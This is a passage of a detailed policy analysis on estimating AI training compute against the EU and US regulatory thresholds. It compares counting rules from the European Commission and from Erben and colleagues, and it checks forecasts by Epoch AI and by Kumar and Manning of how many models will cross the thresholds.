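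A much smaller error could also change the result. The formula leaves out some of the computation used to relate tokens to one another, and this computation grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25. The same proportional correction would put V4-Pro at 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. DeepSeek designed V4 to relate tokens efficiently, so the right correction may be smaller, but an increase of 3% would be enough to cross the threshold.

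### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds of use**

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, and the developer achieves 40% of it:

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 = 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

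This run is just over the EU threshold, and a small change to one input puts it under.

| Change to one input | New estimate (FLOP) | Side of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 39% of peak speed instead of 40% | 9.998 × 10^24 | Below |
| Chips idle for one day of the 30 | 9.9 × 10^24 | Below |
| 20% of peak speed | 5.1 × 10^24 | Below |
| 60% of peak speed | 1.5 × 10^25 | Above |
| Peak speed for 8-bit numbers, used by mistake | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above |

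Erben and colleagues report that chips usually run at 20 to 60% of their peak speed during training. A developer can measure its own percentage, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the training dates has to guess, and the usual range gives compute estimates on both sides of the threshold.

For 23 models with enough published detail to apply both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose requiring developers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean. The European Commission's less demanding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer choose any method, provided it believes the result is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. The developer must count every operation equally, whatever the number format.

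With a 30% margin of error, a model whose estimated training compute is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold. This uncertainty matters a great deal to a developer in that range but much less to whoever sets the threshold, because if the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it increases by 30% in about ten weeks.

### Which operations count

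When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining, the initial run on a large body of general data, made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Developers could leave out later stages without much error. They now use far more compute in those stages, so a model's legal status can depend on which stages count toward the total.

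The Act's preamble defines a model's total training compute as the computation used to enhance its capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under Erben and colleagues' test, developers count computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. The Commission instead tells developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

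| Compute spent on | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the model itself | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Leave out if other models could reuse it | Count, including discarded samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a larger "teacher" model for distillation | Leave out | Leave out |
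| Training a separate reward model | Leave out, unless the two models train each other | Leave out |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Leave out | Leave out if only people learn from them |
| Building a model from several trained ones | Usually count only the largest | Count all of them |

In reinforcement learning, generating a model's attempts at a task can take far more compute than updating the model afterwards. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on it took about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. Under the researchers' second question, the compute used to generate the games counts too, because the games depended on the program's skill at the time.

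The two approaches differ most clearly on synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable data, because a company that buys it cannot reliably know how much compute went into making it. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. The Commission follows the preamble, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used for all 100. A developer that generates its data with another company's closed model will find this hard, because it cannot see the hardware or the number of parameters used.

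Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only a small share of OpenAI's research and development compute, so discarded runs are probably the biggest omission. Leaving out experiments still makes sense for comparing models, because the lessons from a failed run can help every later model and nobody could divide its compute fairly among them.

For combined models, the two rules can give totals that differ tenfold. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models that each took 10^25 operations to train, Erben and colleagues would normally record 10^25 operations, while the Commission would record 10^26. Erben and colleagues chose the lower figure because combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have, but they concede that a developer could use the rule to hide compute.

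### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The Commission uses a one-third rule to decide who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. If the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, the company that made it becomes the new model's provider, the Act's term for the company that bears the legal duties. The Commission made the rule relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more operations in a bigger model, so a fixed number would have been stricter on people who modify large models.

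A modifier that cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new provider's version is one too.

In July 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would use as much as one third of the original model's training compute. Less than a year later, the coding company Cursor far exceeded that share with Composer 2, which it built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning. A Cursor executive said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) that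 only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the original model. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's, or nine times the one-third mark. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that its share rose to 85% for the successor model.

Cursor reports only shares of Composer 2.5's training compute, not totals. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute of a model built on existing parameters includes the compute used to train those parameters. If Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5 made up 15% of the total, Composer 2.5 exceeds 10^25 FLOP as long as Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.5 × 10^24. It probably did, since DeepSeek's much smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 for pretraining alone. Cursor could still argue that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose. If that argument fails, Composer 2.5 is probably a systemic-risk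 model on compute alone, even if Kimi K2.5 is not.

### One model, two legal positions

The later stages of training, known together as post-training, could determine whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds the EU threshold. Its pretraining used about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, so another 3 × 10^23 would take it over. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the post-training pipeline but does not state its total compute there. Estimates for two older models suggest a range. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, added about 1% to the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's earlier R1-Zero at one-fifth of pretraining compute.

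| What the developer counts for V4-Pro | Total (FLOP) | Presumed to be a systemic-risk model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining, plus post-training at 1% of it | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining, plus post-training at 20% of it | 1.16 × 10^25 | Yes |

Even with DeepSeek's internal figures, the answer might not be clear. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model. The Commission lets developers leave out the training of models that serve as teachers in distillation, which would count only the final distillation and not the specialists' training. But elsewhere in the guidelines, it treats everything a developer does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, which would make the specialists stages of V4-Pro and include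 their training. The Commission should clarify which rule applies, because any developer can arrange its post-training in the same way.

Erben and colleagues' proposal would widen the gap. To reduce paperwork, it would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. Post-training equal to a fifth of pretraining is about 17% of the total, so DeepSeek could have left out the operations that put V4-Pro over the threshold.

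This also affects when developers must notify the Commission. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. A model like V4-Pro could therefore begin outside the stricter rules and come under them during post-training, months after the developer planned its main run.

### What a correct count would still miss

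Epoch AI raises three problems with compute-based rules, and better accounting would solve only part of them.

Some operations add far more capability than others for the same compute. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. The scores on hard mathematics problems were 95% and 50%. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. It believes that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because o1-high also takes longer on each answer. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning.

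A regulator could respond by giving operations in reinforcement learning more weight. But nobody has a reliable way to decide how much more they should count than pretraining operations, and Epoch AI points out that the value of this training probably depends on the quality of the pretrained model and the reward model. Any weights could also become outdated quickly. When Epoch AI wrote, compute for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If reasoning training started at 10% of pretraining compute, one more tenfold increase would make the two equal. Growth would then have to slow because developers have limited compute, but weights chosen in 2025 would already be out of date.

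Epoch AI's next problem is compute spent outside the model's own training:

- **Distillation.** DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% of the compute used for the teacher.
- **Synthetic data.** Generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pretraining compute budget. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.
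- **Reward models.** These score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers gave theirs part of the credit for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The Commission's guidelines deal with much of the synthetic data problem, but they deliberately exclude the compute used to train teachers and reward models. The exclusion is defensible, because if a teacher's whole training run were included, a small, weak model that learned from a huge one would count as huge, and the compute of a teacher with 20 students would be counted 20 times. But it also lets developers legally use distillation to make models more capable while staying below the threshold.

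The remaining problem is that web search, programming tools and the software around a model can make it more capable after training without adding to its measured training compute. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's Claude models access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that regulators still use compute to choose which models to examine, but rely more on tests and on rules for particular uses or companies.

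### Compute used when a model runs

Models can also improve their answers by using more compute when answering a question, for example by reasoning at greater length or by producing several answers and picking the best. Erben and colleagues exclude this run-time compute from the threshold because it is used after the developer has finished the model. Excluding it is also practical, because a developer can plan the size of a training run but cannot know in advance how many questions customers will ask or how much compute they will pay for on each one.

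A model has the same legal status at its lowest and highest effort settings. DeepSeek's V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the compute used to pretrain V4-Pro. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash gets results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget, but remains behind on knowledge and the hardest multi-step tasks. For reasoning, run-time compute made up for a roughly fourfold difference in training compute. A developer near a threshold could therefore train a smaller model and let customers pay for longer answers. Regulators who test such a model should use its highest effort setting and realistic tools, because a test at the default setting may miss capabilities that a determined user could draw out.

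The boundary is also less clear than the definition suggests. If a developer trains on outputs that the model produced at run time, generating those outputs becomes part of training. Cursor updates Composer several times a day using its interactions with real customers as a reward signal, so the same operations answer a customer's question and help train the next version. These operations pass Erben and colleagues' second test because they depend on the model's current state, but they take place after deployment, and the Act's preamble covers only operations before deployment. The Commission tells developers to monitor their compute throughout a model's life but has not explained how to divide operations that serve both purposes.

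### What outsiders can check

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but has to trust the developer's figure for training tokens. For most closed models, neither number is public, so outsiders estimate compute from reported chip purchases, guesses about utilisation, and test scores. These estimates can be far from the true figure, and they may not follow the legal definition. Epoch AI, for example, counts pretraining and post-training but not synthetic data generation, so even an accurate Epoch figure could be lower than the EU total.

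Regulators have access to more information. A developer that notifies the Commission must report its total to two significant figures and explain how it calculated that number. The Commission can also request the underlying figures and repeat the calculation by the other method. Erben and colleagues regard a gap of more than tenfold between the two results as evidence of non-compliance. Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, this check would catch a developer that reported 5 × 10^24 for a run of 10^26 but not one that reported 9 × 10^24 for a run of 1.2 × 10^25. A developer could also pass the check by falsifying the inputs to both methods.

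They prefer the hardware method for regulation because it reveals less about a model's design. But hardware records show only that a chip was busy, not what it was working on, so each exception in the definition of training compute makes independent checking harder. For example, the Commission lets developers leave out compute used to run evaluations or train a reward model. If the same chips did that work, the regulator needs the developer's own breakdown to subtract it.

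Confirmation from cloud companies would help least when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same group as the cloud company. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need voluntary cooperation or agreements with other governments. To find undeclared training runs, Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters, requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, and protecting whistleblowers.

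They would also investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The developer of such a model might have under-reported its compute, but it might equally have found a better method. The check is worth making because a regulator would want to know about the model in either case.

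## Forecasting how many models exceed a threshold

Regulators have to read each notification, check the compute total and answer any request for an exemption, so whoever sets a threshold needs some idea of how many models will cross it. Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate this number by extrapolating past trends, and events since then allow a rough test.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast to 2028

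Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from all the compute that developers will use for training and divide it among models:

1. They project the total. Compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and 30 to 40% of it goes to training.
2. They give a share of that total to the year's largest model.
3. They spread the rest over models of different sizes, in a pattern matched to releases from 2020 to 2023.
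4. They work out how many models the compute in each size range would pay for, and count those above the threshold.

As a hypothetical example, suppose developers use a total of 10^27 operations on training in one year, and training the largest model takes a fifth of them.

| Size of model, relative to the largest | Compute for the whole group (FLOP) | Average model (FLOP) | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
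| The largest | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 |
| From a tenth up to the largest | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 10 |
| From a hundredth to a tenth | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 | 20 |
| Smaller | 8 × 10^25 | Varies | Many |

The 11 models in the top two rows are all above the 10^25 threshold, as are a few in the third row. If every run is 4.1 times larger the next year, the average model in the third row rises to about 2.5 × 10^25, and most of that row exceeds the threshold. The number of models above 10^25 roughly doubles, but the number within a factor of ten of the largest stays at 11.

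Kumar and Manning's actual forecasts follow the same pattern. They expect 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). For models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. In a later workshop version with the same figures, they describe growth above the fixed thresholds as faster than linear but slower than exponential, meaning that each year adds more models than the year before but the percentage increase shrinks.

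The training share is probably the weakest part of the method. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests that much less than 30% may go into the runs that produce countable models. But with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a total that is three times too high makes the forecast only about nine months early. The years used for matching are a bigger worry, because they came before developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning.

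### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

Epoch AI works in the opposite order. It estimates the largest training run first and then sizes the other models in relation to it. Three of its six inputs determine the largest run:

**largest run = cost of the hardware × operations per second per dollar × length of the run**

The hardware cost starts at about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, roughly the price of a leading cluster then. Performance per dollar starts at the level of Nvidia's H100 chip and grows about 1.3-fold a year, because chip speed grows about 1.4-fold a year but prices also rise. The training run lasts 100 days at first and lengthens by about 13% a year in the median case.

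The other three inputs are the spread of model sizes from 2010 to 2024, the number of models near the frontier, and the total number of models released each year. Each model's size is its training compute as a fraction of the largest run's, and models near the frontier are those with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. For each year, Epoch AI adjusts the historical spread to match the chosen number of models near the frontier, draws that year's models from it at random, and counts how many exceed each threshold.

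It runs the calculation for three scenarios. In the conservative one, developers finish the clusters already under construction, progress disappoints, and investment levels off. In the median one, past trends continue. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers receive funding.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
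| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Those near the frontier | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

Each scenario's 80% interval reflects only uncertainty in hardware, run length and the spread of model sizes. Investment, the number of releases and the number of models near the frontier differ between scenarios but not within them. The range from 61 to 528 is therefore a better guide to overall uncertainty than any single interval.

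Electricity supply limits the upper end of the forecast. Epoch AI first assumed the largest cluster would cost $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, then cut both figures after calculating the total power all the training runs would need. The revised median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts in 2030, half of what Epoch AI expects AI data centres to have worldwide. The aggressive scenario still needs about 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

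The median scenario also assumes slower growth than its description suggests. Epoch AI estimates that investment has historically grown about threefold a year, but going from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years requires growth of only about 2.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI tested its method by using data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models above four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average, or by 8.5 with data up to 2019. These results are respectable, but the test covered only part of the method, because Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment. Few models exceeded the highest thresholds in 2024, so an error of five could also be large relative to the actual number.

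The two forecasts are close. Epoch AI's median forecast is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028, and Kumar and Manning's is 81 by the end of that year.

### Why smaller models go missing

Epoch AI warns that its projections leave out many smaller models. The projections cover only "notable" models, which set a record, attract many citations or users, cost a lot to train, or matter historically. A model near the frontier nearly always qualifies. One far behind it often does not, and may never get a public estimate of its compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. The projections extrapolate from this last group, so their counts at 10^23 FLOP could be too low by a factor of four.

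By 2030 this warning will apply to the American threshold of 10^26 operations. On Epoch AI's middle assumptions, a $200 billion cluster could carry out a run of about 3 × 10^29 operations, roughly 3,000 times that threshold. The ratio was similar for 10^23 in early 2025, when the largest run was about 4,600 times that level. If the same share of models is left out of the count, the median projection of 235 notable models above 10^26 would imply about 900 models in total. The European threshold would fall equally far below the largest run sooner.

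Epoch AI also counts a model and its post-trained versions as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry. A law that treated each version as a separate model would cover more models.

### Why the count outruns the number of leading developers

As the largest training run grows each year, a fixed threshold covers models further below the frontier, and there are far more models at a hundredth of the frontier's compute than at the frontier. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the historical rate in Epoch AI's projections, a company whose runs are always a hundredth of that size will still cross any fixed threshold about three years after the leader.

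The leading developers also each add several models to the count. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 has 33 entries from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five. The other 14 come from nine companies, including Saudi Aramco, Huawei and the start-up Inflection. A year earlier, the European Commission had expected "a handful of companies".

The number of models above the older 10^23 threshold has already risen sharply. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted two in 2017 and 127 in 2024. The count reached at least 324 in May 2025, although some of that increase may have come from a better search for models.

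The number of models above a threshold eventually grows more slowly, because it cannot exceed the number developers release. In Epoch AI's median forecast, the count above 10^26 FLOP triples during 2026, grows 2.7-fold during 2027, and then grows about 1.7-fold a year on average until 2030. By then, 10^26 FLOP is an average amount of compute for a notable model, and further growth depends mostly on how many models developers publish.

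Neither forecast covers the number of companies, which Epoch AI names as a priority for further work. A legislature that wants to regulate only a few developers would find that number more useful than the number of models. The nearest substitute is Kumar and Manning's steady count of 14 to 16 models a year, which is also the main statistical argument for a frontier-linked threshold.

### The models known to exceed each threshold

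According to Epoch AI's data, at least 33 models had exceeded 10^25 by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates its count of "over 30" to June 2025. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out. These figures are a minimum for 2026, since developers have released many more models since then.

These counts are consistent with the lower part of Kumar and Manning's range. OpenAI released GPT-4, the earliest model on the list, in March 2023, so developers had added about 15 models a year by mid-2025. Reaching the lower figure of 103 by the end of 2028 would take only a modest acceleration, to 20 a year from mid-2025. The median of 165 would take 38 a year, and the upper figure of 306 would take 78.

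The list also allows a check on the steadier forecast. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. Four other models from the first half of that year have estimates above a tenth of that figure, though one, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Four more have no estimate and might qualify. That makes five to nine models in about half a year, which fits the forecast of 14 to 16 a year reasonably well.

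Far fewer models are known to exceed 10^26 than Epoch AI forecast. Its median projection was 10 by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI labels the Opus 4 figure speculative. xAI's Grok 4 brings the total to three. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 by September 2026, ten times the size of Grok 4. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortfall because Grok-3 was unusually large for its time.

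Either developers have trained fewer very large models than expected, or they have trained them and not disclosed the totals. Kaplan's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models supports the first explanation for one leading company. The disclosure covers all of training. McCandlish confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But the disclosure concerns only most Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that the largest ones, sold as Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26.

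### How far undisclosed totals limit the comparison

Eight of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP have no compute figure. Epoch AI includes them because they perform well and their developers own enough hardware. Only nine of the other 25 have what it calls high-precision estimates, mostly worked out from published parameter counts and dataset sizes or from known hardware.

When a developer has published too little information, Epoch AI often infers training compute from test scores. When it checked this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Training Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25.

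The method also tends to overestimate the compute of newer models. As algorithmic efficiency improves, a model needs less compute to reach a given score than a formula fitted to older models predicts. Epoch AI declined to use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, which this bias may help explain. The bias is also a reason to doubt the speculative figure for Opus 4.

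Epoch AI labels the compute estimates in its wider database as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If an estimate of 10^26 is accurate to within a factor of 30, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, so the model might be below the European threshold or at 30 times the American one.

Outsiders therefore cannot say how many models exceeded 10^26 by December 2026. The three known cases and Anthropic's disclosure favour the conservative projection of about 10 over the median of about 30. The median could still be right if Google, OpenAI and Meta have each trained several undisclosed models above the threshold. The Commission can count the models sold in Europe, because developers must report their compute totals to it.

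### The assumptions that matter most

The evidence for rapid growth in AI spending is strong. *Data on AI Models* estimates that AI development budgets grow two- to threefold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, finds that hardware costs doubled every year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

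The assumption that this money goes into larger training runs is doubtful. The number of models above 10^26 appears close to the conservative scenario, even though investment has not followed that scenario. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that this is because developers use a great deal of compute on experiments to find the best training method before paying for a long run. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, so developers who saw this result had little reason to match the size of the run.

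Both forecasts would improve if developers published how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as a standard public measure and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Similar figures from several developers would let forecasters replace Kumar and Manning's assumed training share with an observed one.

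In Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, the price of compute and the length of training runs mattered little compared with investment. If performance per dollar stopped improving for five years, the largest run would be 3.7 times smaller than in Epoch AI's median case. With runs otherwise growing 4.6-fold a year, that is a delay of about ten months. Keeping runs at 100 days instead of letting them lengthen would delay growth by about five months.

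**The concentration of compute** had the largest effect on Epoch AI's early counts. When a threshold is close to the frontier, the number of models above it depends on how many developers can afford runs of that size. Suppose again that developers use 10^27 operations on training in a year. If one model takes half, the rest is enough for at most five others at 10^26. If no model takes more than a tenth, ten models could reach 10^26. By 2030 the number of models near the frontier hardly affects the count above 10^26, because nearly all the models above that threshold are well behind the leaders.

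The spread of compute across all models remains important throughout the forecast. Epoch AI found that using the 2010 spread instead of the 2017 spread could change the counts by a factor of two. The total number of releases matters more each year and is hard to estimate. Notable models with known compute have become slightly less common since 2021, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to slow reporting and greater secrecy. In the conservative scenario, the yearly total grows by only three or four models a year. In the aggressive scenario, the whole decline is a reporting delay and the total grows 25% a year.

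A regulator planning its staff for the next two years should find out how many developers are preparing training runs near the threshold, and it can do this by asking them. For a threshold meant to last until 2030, the number of ordinary models matters more, but public data on those models are the least complete.

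## Testing a threshold against a spending slowdown and an overshoot

A regulator can judge a threshold without knowing how fast training runs will grow, by working out what it would cover at several growth rates, including unlikely ones, and checking whether each result would be acceptable. Epoch AI's three scenarios are a large version of this test. The worked examples below use a much smaller version, with illustrative inputs, to show why the results differ.

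### Twelve developers at two growth rates

Suppose there are twelve developers, ranked by the compute used in their biggest training runs. The largest uses 10^27 FLOP, and each of the others uses half as much as the one ranked above it. The 10^27 figure is invented but plausible, since it is twice the training compute of Grok 4, and Vladimir Nesov guessed in the discussion under backslashN's post that Anthropic's next large pretraining run would take about 1.5 × 10^27.

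Every developer's training run then grows at the same rate for two years. Fourfold growth a year is close to the long-run trend. Growth would be roughly 1.3-fold a year if budgets stopped rising and growth came only from cheaper chips.

| Developer | Start (FLOP) | After two years at 4-fold | After two years at 1.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^27 | 8.5 × 10^26 |
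| 3 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 4.2 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 6 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| 7 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 8 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 9 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 11 | 9.8 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
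| 12 | 4.9 × 10^23 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^23 |
| **Above 10^26** | **4** | **8** | **5** |
| **Above 10^25** | **7** | **11** | **8** |

Each developer's training runs use half as much compute as those of the next-larger developer, so one more developer crosses any fixed threshold each time everyone's compute doubles. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles twice, and two more developers cross each year. If it grows 1.3-fold a year, doubling takes about 2.6 years, so one more developer crosses in that time.

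The slowdown gives a regulator that wants to keep the number of covered developers small little reason to change its threshold. With 1.3-fold growth, the number covered by a 10^26 threshold rises from four to five in two years. The fifth developer exceeds the threshold by only 6%, so with 1.25-fold growth the number would have stayed at four.

The result also depends on how much the developers' compute differs. If each used a quarter as much as the developer ranked above it, rather than half, two would exceed 10^26 at the start, and fourfold annual growth would add one a year instead of two. A regulator running this test on real companies should replace the assumed halving with its best estimates of their training runs, especially for companies just below the threshold.

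### One efficient developer

The count says nothing about what the uncounted developers can build. Suppose one of them starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of the 10^26 threshold, and its algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, which is at the high end of published estimates. It crosses the threshold once its training compute has doubled:

**years to cross = log 2 ÷ log (yearly growth in compute)**

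**effective compute at crossing = 2 × 6^(years to cross)**

With fourfold growth, the developer crosses the threshold after half a year, when its effective compute is about 5 times its starting level. With 1.3-fold growth, it crosses after about 2.6 years, when its effective compute is about 227 times its starting level.

To match the second model using its original methods, the developer would have needed about 1.1 × 10^28 operations, eleven times the largest run in the industry at the start of the example. Under a law that relies only on the operation count, the developer has no duties until that point.

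The developer is less capable on any given date with slow growth than with fast growth. After two years, its effective compute has risen 61-fold in the slow case and 576-fold in the fast case. But by then it has been regulated for a year and a half in the fast case, while in the slow case it is still below the threshold. A slowdown can therefore reduce the number of developers the threshold covers and let much more capability build up below it.

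The 227 figure is far more sensitive to the inputs than the other number, and the direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If budgets froze and training compute grew at that rate instead of 1.3-fold, the developer would cross after 1.7 years with about 45 times its starting effective compute. A developer that started at 8 × 10^25 would need only a quarter more compute to cross, and at 1.3-fold growth it would do so within a year, with about 6 times its starting effective compute. If training compute didn't grow at all, it would never cross.

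### Would efficiency slow down too?

The main objection to this example is that it slows the growth of compute but assumes efficiency keeps improving at the same rate. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so a developer whose budget stops growing may also find new methods more slowly.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) turns this objection into a model. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation nonprofit METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

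The model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency, A, grows with the compute spent on experiments, E, but new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate:

**yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here λ says how much extra experimental compute speeds up research, and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. After a while the growth rate of A settles down to a fixed multiple of the growth rate of E:

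**growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E**

Growth rates are logarithmic, so a fourfold yearly rise is a rate of log 4. While compute grows quickly, efficiency adjusts to a new rate within months. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of time horizon must be proportional to that of total research and development compute, so halving one halves the other.

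In this relation, the illustrative figures of sixfold efficiency growth and fourfold compute growth give λ ÷ β = log 6 ÷ log 4, or about 1.29. When compute growth falls to 1.3-fold a year, efficiency growth falls to 1.3^1.29, or about 1.4-fold a year. The developer still takes 2.6 years to cross the threshold, but its effective compute is then about 5 times the starting level, the same as in the fast case, so the hidden build-up of capability disappears. Under these assumptions, any slowdown that affects training and research equally delays the crossing without changing the capability of the model that crosses.

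Anyone who uses the 227 figure therefore has to explain why research would continue at its old pace. There are several reasons to expect something in between.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let progress depend on researchers as well as compute, giving researchers about two-thirds of the weight and using OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. If staff kept growing at that rate, annual efficiency growth in the example would fall from sixfold to about 2.5-fold, rather than to 1.4-fold. The developer would then cross the threshold with about 23 times its starting effective compute. Including researchers matters less to their own forecasts, where halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

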